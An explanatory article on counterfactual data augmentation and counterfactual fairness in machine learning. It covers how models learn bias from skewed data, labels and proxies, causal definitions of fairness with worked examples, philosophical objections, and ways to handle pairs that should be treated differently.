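# Counterfactual data for reducing bias in machine learning models

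## How models pick up bias, and what a counterfactual example is

Counterfactual data are altered copies of the items that developers use to train or test a machine-learning model. Each copy, called a counterfactual example, changes a person's protected attribute (a characteristic such as race, sex, religion or age on which a decision should not depend) and keeps whatever does not depend on that attribute. The original and its copy form a counterfactual pair. Developers train models on the copies so that predictions stop depending on the attribute. Auditors run a finished model on both members of a pair and check whether its predictions differ. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) describe classifiers of online comments that rated "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" nontoxic.

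The classifier learned that difference in training; nobody programmed it. A classifier starts without a definition of toxicity. Developers give it labeled examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as it can make them. The algorithm gives weight to any feature that improves the match, even if the feature is unrelated to what the label stands for.

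Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced one classifier's bias to its training data. They trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had marked toxic or non-toxic. The word "gay" occurred in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. If the training comments were toxic at a similar rate to the test comments, about 9.6 percent, then roughly 58 percent of those containing "gay" were toxic. A model that treats the word as a sign of toxicity will be right more often than not on such data, but it will also give a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man", as early versions of the classifier did.

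### Three sources of bias

The Wikipedia case is an example of skewed co-occurrence, which can bias a model even if the raters make no mistakes. On those pages, at least, people used the word more often in abuse than in ordinary talk, and the model had too few harmless examples to learn that the word itself was not abusive.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured the same thing in a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. Men's share of the images with crime-related captions was 57 percent larger than their share of the whole collection. For people the labelling software classified as Middle Eastern, it was 206 percent larger. The team then compared the gender balance of images matching more than two thousand social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", with the gender bias of CLIP, which matches images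 to text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images. A linear fit based on how often each gender appeared with each category explained 60 to 70 percent of the variation in the models' gender bias. The results for race were inconclusive because the data had too few images of non-white people in the chosen categories.

A second source of bias is labels that record past prejudice. If admissions officers marked women down, a model that accurately predicts the officers' scores will mark women down too. Labels can also cause bias when they accurately measure the wrong thing. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) cites the known case of algorithms that predict a patient's future medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. White patients on average spend more than equally sick Black patients, so even a model that predicts spending perfectly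 understates the needs of Black patients.

The third is underrepresentation, which means having too few examples of a group. The usual worry is that a model fits the majority's patterns and makes more errors on everyone else. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested how much this matters compared with biased labels. They corrupted the training data, kept the test data intact, and measured the gap between two groups in the true positive rate, which is the share of actual positives that the model marks positive. On Adult, a standard dataset where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000, the gap between men and women started at 0.08. Removing every woman from the training data raised it to 0.21. Relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners raised it by the same amount, and relabelling all of them raised it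 to 0.55.

On most of the other datasets, removing the disadvantaged group barely changed the gap. This surprising result comes mostly from tables of personal data and fairly simple models. On chest X-rays, however, removing women widened the gap from 0.01 to 0.06. Still, the overall result is a reason to check labels before adding more people from a neglected group.

It can be hard to tell from a model's behaviour where its bias came from. An internal hiring tool at Amazon once penalized résumés containing terms like "women's", and most commentators blamed prejudice in the company's past hiring. Isley and colleagues suggest another possible cause. If the data omit a job-relevant factor that correlates with gender, a model will use gender as a substitute for it, even when the labels are fair. They saw signs of this in their own admissions data, where a model trained on the officers' real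 scores slightly favoured women. The effect almost disappeared when they gave the model a broader set of features.

### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Removing the protected attribute from the data, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, can fail badly. In the income experiment above, Ceccon and colleagues had withheld gender from the model, and the gap of 0.55 still arose.

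The bias got in through proxies, which are features other than the protected attribute that carry information about it. A second model could tell women from men using the remaining columns of Adult, with an AUC of 0.93. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) On two datasets where the other columns predicted race only weakly, with AUCs just under 0.7, even flipping every positive label of the disadvantaged group did not significantly widen the gap. Prejudice in the labels is most harmful when the model can infer who belongs to which group.

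Postcodes are the standard example of a proxy. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank whose records contain nothing about skin colour, but whose system learns that people from a certain postal code tend to default. Barocas and Selbst call such cases "redundant encodings" because the data hold the same fact more than once, so deleting one copy leaves the others.

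A feature can reveal who belongs to a group even when its overall correlation with membership is low. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works at the lending company Upstart, gives the hypothetical example of a yes-or-no feature that is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for a few people inside it. On average the feature reveals little about membership, but each "yes" identifies a member with certainty, and a flexible model can treat those people differently.

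Proxies are a bigger problem in text than in tables, because almost any word can be one. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) trained classifiers to predict people's occupations from nearly 400,000 online biographies, then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". The gaps between men and women shrank, and accuracy stayed about the same. But large gaps remained for some occupations, and a model could still use words like "husband" and "mother" to predict the subject's gender correctly 65.5 to 68.2 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance.

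Newer models can detect much fainter hints. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of eight combinations of ethnicity and gender. One language model could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages alone. It needed several markers together to identify gender. Its score, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.47 with languages only to 0.77 with activities and 0.98 with all the markers. Across 18 models, résumés with the markers of Chinese and Caucasian men tended to rank highest and those of Malay and Indian candidates lowest, though the qualifications were identical. Because the team chose its markers from common stereotypes, the experiment measures how susceptible the models are and provides little evidence about rates of discrimination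 in real hiring.

Isley and colleagues worked out how much of the prejudice in the labels gets through. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme, which officers had scored from 4 to 20, and altered the scores so that men gained $b$ points on average and women lost $b$. Then they trained a model on embeddings of the applications (lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text), leaving out gender. Finally they rewrote each application in a male and a female version and compared the predictions. In their setting the average difference is

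$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_0 + 2b\,(p_m - p_f)$$

where $\text{bias}_0$ is the difference that the model would show with unaltered scores, and $p_m$ and $p_f$ are the average probabilities that the applicant is a man, judging from the embedding of the male and of the female version. If the embedding held no trace of gender, the bracket would be zero and the injected prejudice would not show up between the two versions. They estimated it at 0.91. A one-point advantage for men therefore put about 1.8 points between two versions of the same application. At $b = 2.5$, hardly any women were left in the top fifth of the ranking. Neutral wording did not hide gender either: after the team had replaced names, pronouns and other obvious signs, a model could still predict it with an AUC of 81.3 percent.

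Deleting the proxies too would often remove information that a decision legitimately needs. The length of a credit history, for example, helps predict repayment but also reveals age. Counterfactual data can instead be used to weaken the link between the attribute and the label while keeping the features.

### What should be equal

Some definitions of fairness compare whole groups. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions, so a bank that approves 30 percent of the men who apply must also approve 30 percent of the women. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The bank must approve men and women at the same rate among applicants who would repay, and likewise among those who would default. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, count both among the most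 widely used criteria. The two can conflict. If a larger share of women than men would repay, a perfectly accurate model satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity.

A counterfactual pair compares one person with a hypothetical version of the same person, and involves no group statistics. In the simplest formulation, which Benítez-Peña and colleagues also give, the hypothetical version has the other value of the protected attribute and is otherwise identical.

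Keeping everything else the same is difficult, because other things might also have been different if the person had been of the other gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues were careful about this. When they swapped the gendered words in their biographies, the predicted occupation changed for 4.6 to 12.2 percent of them, depending on the model. The swap shows how the classifier responds to the other gender's words, but not what it would predict if the subject had been of the other gender, because a woman with the same career might have described it differently.

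One needs a causal model to say what would have changed along with the attribute. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a causal model as having three parts: unobserved background factors, observable variables, and an equation for each observable variable that states how the others and the background factors produce it. In the paper's car insurance example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else.

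For simplicity, let $R$ be 1 for members of that race and 0 for others, let $U$ be aggressiveness, let the taste for red cars be $C = R + U$, and let the accident rate be $Y = U$. An insurer that predicts accidents from car colour alone charges members of the race more for the same driving. An insurer that also uses race can cancel out its effect and recover aggressiveness by computing $C - R = U$. Deleting race from the data therefore creates the unfairness in this example. To make a counterfactual example from this model, we change $R$, keep $U$ the same, and recompute $C$. Kusner and colleagues use this idea to define counterfactual fairness, which requires that the prediction for a person would be the same had the protected attribute been different.

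### A worked example

Suppose a training set has 100 comments that mention one group by term A and another 100 that mention a second group by term B. Raters marked 60 of the comments with term A as toxic, and 10 of those with term B. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) copies every comment, replaces each term with the other in the copy, and gives the copy the same label as the original.

| | Before: toxic / all | Copies received from the other term | After: toxic / all |
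|---|---|---|---|
| Term A | 60 / 100 | 10 / 100 | 70 / 200 |
| Term B | 10 / 100 | 60 / 100 | 70 / 200 |

Both terms now have a toxicity rate of 35 percent. Which term a comment contains no longer helps predict its label, so training doesn't push the model to treat the terms differently.

The arithmetic assumes that the original labels are correct and stay correct after the swap. A swap can make a label wrong, because a remark that is harmless about one group can be an insult about another. Such asymmetric pairs need separate treatment. The original labels can also be wrong. Suppose 20 of the 60 toxic labels on term A came from raters' prejudice. With correct labels, each term would have 50 toxic comments out of 200 after the swap. Instead, each has 70, because swapping spreads the raters' error evenly across both terms without removing it.

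The other assumption is that no other word indicates the group. Suppose that 50 of the comments with term A also contain some word W, that 40 of those are toxic, and that W never occurs with term B. Before the swap, 80 percent of the comments with W are toxic. Afterwards, W appears in 100 comments, half with each term, and 80 of them are toxic, so the rate is still 80 percent. A model can therefore still treat W as a sign of toxicity and give a high score to a harmless comment about group A that contains W.

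Dixon and colleagues instead balanced their data by adding 4,620 extracts from Wikipedia articles, nearly all of them harmless, to offset the terms with the most skewed counts. Real text has the advantage of showing a term in new contexts, which a copy with only the term swapped does not.

### Two other meanings of "counterfactual"

A counterfactual explanation shows a person what change would have altered a decision already made. For example, the bank would have approved your loan if your income had been £3,000 higher. The change is usually to a feature that the decision may properly depend on. Swapping a protected attribute is instead meant to find or remove a dependence that should not exist.

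The other meaning is easier to confuse with CDA, because researchers often call the result "counterfactually augmented data". An editor makes a small change to an item to flip its label. For example, changing "a gripping film" to "a tedious film" flips the label from positive to negative, so the model learns to change its answer with that word. The pairs described above normally keep the same label, so the model learns to give the same answer for both versions.

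## The case for treating pairs alike, and the objections

Researchers tested employers with altered job applications long before anyone tested models that way. In these studies, they randomly vary a sign of the applicant's race, usually the name, and count the replies. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés, which they adapted from real ones and graded as higher or lower quality. Most employers received two résumés of each grade, one randomly assigned a name like Emily Walsh and the other a name like Lakisha Washington. The researchers took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and dropped a few, such as Maurice and Jerome, because people they asked in Chicago did not reliably connect them with the expected race.

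Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45 percent of those with Black-sounding names. By the study's estimate, a white-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as about eight extra years of experience would. Better credentials raised the rate from 8.50 to 10.79 percent for applicants with white-sounding names, but only from 6.19 to 6.70 percent for those with Black-sounding names, a rise too small to distinguish from chance.

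In earlier experiments, researchers sent pairs of trained actors to interviews, and critics pointed out that two actors always differ in more than race. A résumé can go out under either name, and if the names are assigned at random, other differences between the résumés can explain the gap only by luck.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Within 30 days, the companies contacted 25.1 percent of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0 percent of those with distinctively Black names. White names had a 9 percent advantage, compared with 50 percent in the earlier study. Very large employers may be less biased, and these applications also drew far more replies overall, so a two-point gap is proportionally smaller. The gap varied among companies, with the worst fifth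 accounting for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

Both experiments produced averages over many employers and résumés, because no employer saw the same résumé under two names. They could not show how a different name would have changed the outcome of one particular application. This is easier to study in models, because an auditor can run both versions of each item and compare the results.

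The experiments matter to lawyers as well as economists. According to Phenomenal World (2019), the computer scientist Judea Pearl supports his causal account of discrimination with a US court ruling, under which the question is whether the employer would have done the same "had the employee been of a different race" and everything else had been equal. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) finds this idea in résumé experiments, in US law and in the fairness criteria that researchers write for algorithms.

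### The definition

The best-known of those criteria is counterfactual fairness. Take a person whose protected attribute is $a$ and whose other recorded features are $x$. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if every such person satisfies

$$P(\hat Y_{a}=y \mid x, a) = P(\hat Y_{a'}=y \mid x, a)$$

whatever the prediction $y$ and the alternative value $a'$. Here $\hat Y_{a'}$ is the prediction that the person would get if we set the attribute to $a'$ and let everything that depends on it change too, while the unobserved background factors $U$ stay the same.

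The left side is the probability that the model predicts $y$ for this person with their actual attribute. The right side is that probability if the same person's attribute had been $a'$. Both sides have the same condition after the bar because they describe the same person, who has one actual record. The definition uses probabilities because a record rarely determines the background factors exactly.

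A predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the attribute does not cause, directly or through other variables. If we switch the attribute and recompute the model, those variables keep their values, so the predictor gives the same output. The background factors $U$ are such variables, so any function of $U$ alone is counterfactually fair.

Kusner and colleagues expect that many problems will have few, if any, recorded features that race and sex don't affect, since both can affect schooling, income, address and test scores. A developer then has to use a causal model to estimate the background factors. That model is partly guesswork, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even data from experiments on every variable, and they can give different counterfactuals.

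### Red cars and heavily policed neighbourhoods

The red-car example from the previous section shows how a regression can satisfy the definition or break it. Write $A$ for race, $U$ for aggressiveness, $X = A + U$ for the taste for red cars and $Y = U$ for the accident rate. Suppose half of drivers belong to the group and $U$ has a variance of 1. An insurer that fits a line to car colour alone gets a slope of

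$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{1}{0.25+1} = 0.8$$

Its prediction is therefore $0.8X$, or $0.8U + 0.8A$, plus a constant, so members of the group get a predicted accident rate 0.8 higher for the same driving. Fitting both $X$ and $A$ recovers $U$ as $X - A$, as before. This predictor uses the attribute and something the attribute causes, but the two influences cancel. So avoiding everything downstream of the attribute is sufficient for counterfactual fairness but not necessary.

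An auditor who changes the race column but leaves car colour alone will get this case backwards. The unfair predictor passes because its prediction from colour doesn't change, while the fair one fails because its prediction from $X - A$ changes by a full unit. This test compares two different people, because someone outside the group who likes red cars as much as a member does must be a more aggressive driver. To test the same person, the auditor has to change the taste for red cars along with race.

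In the other example, a city predicts crime to decide where to send police. Its analyst joins a register of residents to arrest records. Because housing is segregated, race affects where people live, and police make more arrests in neighbourhoods they patrol more heavily. For simplicity, let $X = A + U$ measure how heavily police patrol a resident's neighbourhood, and let the arrest rate be $Y = U + X = 2U + A$. A regression on race and neighbourhood predicts the arrest rate perfectly, but the prediction still changes by one unit when race changes.

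Adding race to the inputs made the insurer's model fair because race had no effect on accidents. This would not work for the city, where race affects arrests, but the analyst could instead compute $X - A$ and predict from that alone. Equalizing true positive rates across races would not solve the problem, since calculating those rates assumes that arrest records show who committed crimes, and someone without a record may have committed a crime and not been caught.

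Kusner and colleagues use a single variable, $U$, to represent both socioeconomic factors and policing practices. Even the fair version, which removes the effect of race, still predicts arrests rather than crime.

The definition can also rule out a perfectly accurate predictor. Suppose prejudiced employers turn away members of one group, who then default on loans more often because they lack jobs. A bank that foresaw every default would violate counterfactual fairness, because some of those defaults would not have happened if the applicant had belonged to another group. Kusner and colleagues concede that banks may find this unfair, since the bank bears the cost of discrimination it did not cause. They answer with the hope that fair lending could weaken the discrimination over time, but they have no measurements. Anyone who thinks a lender should answer only for its own conduct will want a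 narrower rule that excludes only some effects of the attribute.

### Why an average of zero is not enough

An auditor might use a weaker test, which requires only that the average prediction stay the same when everyone's attribute is switched. Kusner and colleagues reject this test because a model could discriminate strongly against half the people and strongly in favour of the other half and still pass. Suppose 100 women apply for loans, and treating them as men would raise 50 of their scores by 20 points and lower the other 50 by 20. The average change is zero, but all 100 scores depend on sex.

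Something similar happens in real hiring. Kline and colleagues also randomized the sex that the names suggested, and found that companies contacted men and women at about the same rate on average. But the gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, roughly symmetrically around zero. Clothing shops tended to favour women, and wholesalers of durable goods tended to favour men. These preferences offset each other in the average, but a wholesaler's preference for men doesn't help a man who applied only to clothing shops.

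An individual employer's result may be due to luck, though. In the Boston and Chicago experiment, 8.4 percent of employers favoured the white-sounding names and 3.5 percent favoured the Black-sounding ones. Some of those differences were surely luck, because each employer saw at most four résumés. Kline and colleagues could correct for luck because they sent each company hundreds of applications. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, no difference within a pair is due to luck. For this reason, Garg and colleagues average the absolute differences within pairs, so that differences in opposite directions do not cancel out.

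### Treating similar people similarly

The demand that pairs get equal treatment resembles an older one. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. They write this as

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are two people, $M(x)$ gives the probabilities of the possible decisions for $x$, $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $d$ measures how different the two people are for the task at hand. With a yes-or-no decision and the simplest choice of $D$, a distance of 0.1 means that the two people's chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Treating everyone identically always satisfies the rule, so the classifier's owner looks for the most useful classifier among those that obey it.

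Dwork and colleagues wanted to protect individuals in ways that group statistics cannot. A firm can accept equal shares of two groups and still pick the wrong members of one of them, perhaps to make that group look unqualified. Their rule prevents this, as long as someone can supply the measure $d$. They suggest that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They admit that justifying the measure is one of the hardest parts of the scheme.

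A counterfactual pair settles one small part of that measure by setting the distance between a person and that person's counterfactual version to zero. It places no limit on how a model treats two real people. A model that scored résumés by their typeface would treat every counterfactual pair alike and still be unfair to applicants whose typeface scored poorly. The older rule can also allow unfair treatment. If whoever writes $d$ counts a taste for red cars as a relevant difference between drivers, the insurer may go on charging for it. Counterfactual fairness requires a causal model, while Dwork and colleagues' rule requires a measure of similarity, and I see no general reason to expect people to agree more readily on one than on the other.

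### Whether the "same person" can have another race

All of this assumes that a person of one race has a counterpart of another race who is otherwise the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) rejects this assumption in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up to see how New York treats him as a white man. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that disguises and invented names get around the practical difficulty of changing someone's race, but denies that they isolate race.

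The argument starts from the view, which Kohler-Hausmann attributes to most academics and judges, that races are not biological kinds. Slavery, colonization, segregation and immigration law created them over centuries. On this view, skin colour and names are only signs of a social position, but they affect how people interpret everything else about a person. If so, two people cannot be identical in every relevant way except race. Anyone who calls an act discriminatory has to explain what the racial category consists of and why it is wrong to act on it, and measuring the effect of changing a name or skin colour cannot settle either question.

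In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) object to causal models. These models assume modularity, meaning that we can change one mechanism without changing the others. They argue that this assumption fails when a feature is part of what a category is, rather than an effect of it.

Their main example is Catholicism. Suppose a diagram has an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday mass". The model then lets us replace mass with Saturday services at a synagogue for every Catholic, without changing Catholicism or its other effects. That is absurd, because going to mass is part of what makes the religion what it is. The claim is about Catholicism as a category, so it allows for individual Catholics who skip mass.

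Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say the same of sex. In the 1970s Berkeley's graduate school admitted 44 percent of the men who applied and 35 percent of the women, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. Causal analysts separate the direct effect of sex on admission from its effect through the choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society, so removing it would change the very category being studied. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024) lists Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) among others who question whether one can intervene on social categories.

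It is unclear how far this objection extends. Attending Mass is plausibly part of being Catholic, but preferring red cars is hardly part of being a certain race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann leave open how to decide which features make up a category, so a developer cannot tell from their argument alone which arrows in a diagram are mistakes.

### Replies from people who build the pairs

Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to claim that race and sex cannot be causes. They treat "changing race" as shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. They add that an experiment that varies names changes one aspect of race, how others perceive it. This reply suits automated decisions well, since a model that screens applications uses only the information in them.

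Garg and colleagues make a narrower claim, about changing identity words in comments rather than people's identities. They therefore say that Kohler-Hausmann's concern does not apply to their work. They draw the same distinction when discussing a dispute in epidemiology over counterfactuals about race, citing VanderWeele and Robinson (2014).

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, respond to the point about perception. A prosecutor might read a file and take the suspect to be Black. To measure the effect of perceived race, researchers usually hold criminal record and social class constant. But if seeing someone as Black already involves beliefs about class, holding those beliefs constant removes part of the perception the researchers meant to measure. Researchers who do so anyway are making a moral judgement about which beliefs a prosecutor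 may act on. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask researchers to state and defend such judgements, not to give up experiments on discrimination.

Bertrand and Mullainathan used their résumé experiment to check whether employers were reacting to class. They compared each name's callback rate with the education of mothers who gave their children that name, and found little relationship. In another résumé experiment, Kline and colleagues could not detect any difference in callback rates between first names of the same race and sex. Both results make it less likely that a few unusual names produced the racial gap in callbacks. Neither can show what employers believed about Black applicants in general, the question Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise.

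In many audits, the reason for a gap would not change the verdict. US guidance forbids employers from basing hiring decisions on assumptions about a person's race, so an employer who infers lower productivity from a name is no more justified than one who dislikes the name. In medicine, however, some inferences from a patient's sex are correct and useful, so the auditor of a medical model has to decide which inferences to allow before interpreting the size of a gap.

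### Holding the attribute fixed

Bynum and two colleagues, including Loftus, who also co-wrote *Counterfactual Fairness*, leave the person's race or sex as it is and ask what else would have had to be different for the decision to change. They use backtracking counterfactuals, which keep every equation in the causal model and change only the starting conditions. This method does not need modularity because it does not override an equation to set the attribute, as an ordinary counterfactual does.

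In their example, an employer hires anyone from the majority group but hires others only if they are qualified. Suppose qualifications follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and anyone above 0 counts as qualified. The employer rejects a minority applicant at −1. In the usual test, switching the applicant to the majority group changes the rejection to an offer. The backtracking test keeps the applicant in the minority and considers only alternative histories that end in an offer. If qualifications can vary freely, they are above 0 in all of those histories and average about 0.8. For a majority applicant, every history ends in an offer, so the average is 0.

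One of their criteria requires qualifications to have the same distribution in a person's successful histories as in the whole population's successful histories, and this employer fails it. They also measure the effort needed to get the job. The minority applicant at −1 would have to gain more than one point, while a majority applicant at −1 would not need to improve.

The method still needs a causal model, and someone must choose which features a person could realistically change. Bynum and colleagues also warn that a measure of qualifications may partly reflect access to resources, so requiring the same score from everyone may be unfair. Backtracking also cannot replace counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), because its alternative histories keep the attribute and change the qualifications, and CDA needs copies that do the opposite.

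### Which claims the objections affect

How much the objection matters depends on what the developer or auditor concludes from a pair.

| Conclusion | What the test compares | Does it matter that race or sex may not be separable? |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores this comment higher with one group's name in it than with another's | Two texts | No |
| The model marks applicants down because they are Black | Two applications with different names | Only for what the name stands for |
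| This woman would have got the loan if she had been a man | A real person and an imagined one | Yes |

The first conclusion needs no theory of race or sex, because both texts exist and the model's scores for them can be compared directly. The second is safe as a claim about names, but extending it to race requires assuming that the names convey race and little else, and that the result holds for Black applicants whose names do not signal their race. For this reason, Bertrand and Mullainathan warn that their results do not represent the average African American.

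Text edits still face some objections. The point about Catholicism becomes a practical problem of wording. If a developer changes "Christians" to "Jews" in "Christians go to church", the sentence becomes odd, and that oddness may affect the model's output. Changing "church" to "temple" as well makes the sentence more natural, but the developer has then decided that the place of worship should change with the religion. Social meaning can also make a pair asymmetric. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", where only the first is a common insult.

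A developer who wants a realistic counterfactual from a table of personal data also has to decide whether to change columns such as salary, career breaks and job title. That decision depends on the claims about persons that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann dispute.

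## Deciding which differences the model should ignore

Before making any pairs, a developer should write down when the protected attribute may change the model's output. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) gives both members of a pair the same label, and a pairing loss penalizes the model for giving them different outputs. Both methods push the model toward the same output even for an asymmetric pair, whose members should get different outputs.

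### When copying the label is a mistake

Garg and colleagues introduced such pairs with the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Suppose raters marked the first sentence toxic and the second harmless, and each occurs once in the training data. After CDA, each sentence appears once as toxic and once as harmless, so the best a model can do is give both a toxicity score of 50 percent. If the insult was originally nine times as common, 90 percent of the examples of each sentence are toxic after CDA, and the model learns to give the harmless "That's so straight" a score of 90 percent.

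Stereotypes cause the same problem less visibly. Calling someone a terrorist does more harm if the person is Muslim than if the person is an atheist, so a model that must score both remarks alike may underrate the first. In Garg and colleagues' experiment, a model trained to score paired comments alike missed 83 toxic comments that it had caught without this training, and 27 of them had a counterpart that should have received a different score.

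The mistake can also produce bad advice. If a man of 55 asks a chatbot which cancer tests to discuss with his doctor, a good answer may mention the prostate. If the chatbot gives a woman of 55 the same answer, it recommends a test for an organ she doesn't have and leaves out breast screening. Some laws also treat groups differently. The US military draft has applied to men but not to women, so a chatbot that tells men and women the same thing about their own obligations will misinform one group.

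### Filtering out asymmetric pairs

Garg and colleagues tried a simple filter that required equal scores only for comments raters had marked non-toxic. They expected most asymmetric pairs to involve toxic comments, since most swaps will make a remark harmless if it is toxic only because of the group it attacks. The filter misses some cases, such as a harmless comment about "black power" that becomes toxic when the phrase is changed to "white power".

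Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, filtered each swap separately. They used the language model GPT-2 to estimate the probability of the original sentence and each altered copy, and kept only copies at least as probable as the original. A sentence about terrorism usually becomes less probable when another group replaces "Muslims", so the filter drops that copy. The method detects stereotyped sentences by using the stereotypes that GPT-2 has learned.

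They then trained hate-speech classifiers on about 27,000 posts from the social network Gab and measured F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses hateful posts or flags harmless ones. Without a pairing loss, F1 was 73.3. Applying the loss to all swaps within the same category, such as one racial group for another, cut F1 to 62.1. With Garg and colleagues' filter it was 70.0, and with the new filter it was 73.3. On posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, even the unfiltered same-category swaps raised F1, from 78.5 to 80.3, so asymmetric pairs don't always lower it.

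The new filter is unreliable on individual pairs, however. When annotators from the research team chose which of two swaps better preserved a sentence's hatefulness and plausibility, they agreed with the filter 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The filter can reduce the number of bad pairs in a large training set, but someone still has to decide what counts as a bad pair.

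### A rule with three labels

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) sorted pairs of chatbot prompts into three classes they call invariant, dependent and agnostic. The table describes these classes in plainer words and adds what a developer can do with each.

| Label | When to use it | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | The attribute has no bearing on a correct answer | Cooking instructions for a Black or a white user | Train and test for equal treatment |
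| Different | A correct answer has to change with the attribute | Notable female or male filmmakers | Write a separate answer or label for each version |
| Either | A tailored answer and a neutral one are both reasonable | Advice before a blind date | Leave the pair out of training for equal treatment |

Demir and colleagues label a pair "different" in four cases: one version describes something that cannot happen, the two answers have to name different people, a person's health or other risks depend on the attribute, or the user asks about resources that differ between the groups. Whoever chooses this label must name the specific content that should differ, which keeps stereotypes out. For example, a labeller who feels that women asking about savings need more reassurance will struggle to name a fact about saving that changes with the user's sex. Positively framed requests are "same" by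 default, and cases that the policy cannot settle are labelled "either". About two-thirds of the pairs in their dataset were labelled "same".

Even when a case is labeled "different", only some parts of the answer may change. The man and the woman who ask about cancer tests should hear about different tests, but in equal detail and without extra reassurance for the woman. So it helps to record, next to each such label, which parts may change.

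### Testing for too much sameness

A developer who labels everything "same" will do well on most fairness tests. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 sets of test questions for language models and found that 32 give a model a higher score for ignoring group differences. They wrote 16,000 questions to test whether models recognize differences that matter.

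The questions come in eight sets of 2,000. In each set, half the questions call for treating two groups differently and half for treating them the same, and the model chooses one group, the other group or neither. Four sets test facts. For example, one question describes a clothing shop that bans headwear and asks what it may forbid a job applicant to wear. The answer is a baseball cap but not a hijab, because US employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. The other four sets test value judgements, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume contest with a cash prize, a Lakota tribal member or a white American.

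Wang and colleagues report two scores:

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C} \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

On questions where the groups differ, $A$ is the number of times the model picks the right group, $B$ the number of times it picks the wrong group, and $C$ the number of times it picks neither. On questions where the groups should be treated the same, $D$ and $E$ are the number of times it picks one group or the other. A model that picks the right group on 600 of 1,000 questions of the first kind, and wrongly picks a group on 200 of 1,000 questions of the second kind, scores 0.6 on the first measure and 600/800, or 0.75, on the second. Random guessing scores one-third on both.

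They tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o did best on existing fairness tests, scoring at least 0.95, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new questions. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores.

When Wang and colleagues gave three of the larger models prompts such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes", DiffAware fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to pay attention to group differences raised DiffAware on the value questions, but generally lowered CtxtAware, because they also began to distinguish between groups when they shouldn't.

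These experiments changed the models' instructions, not their training, so they are only indirect evidence about models trained on counterfactual pairs. In a separate comparison of five models, the versions trained to follow instructions did better on both scores than the versions without that training, so this ordinary training had not made the problem worse overall.

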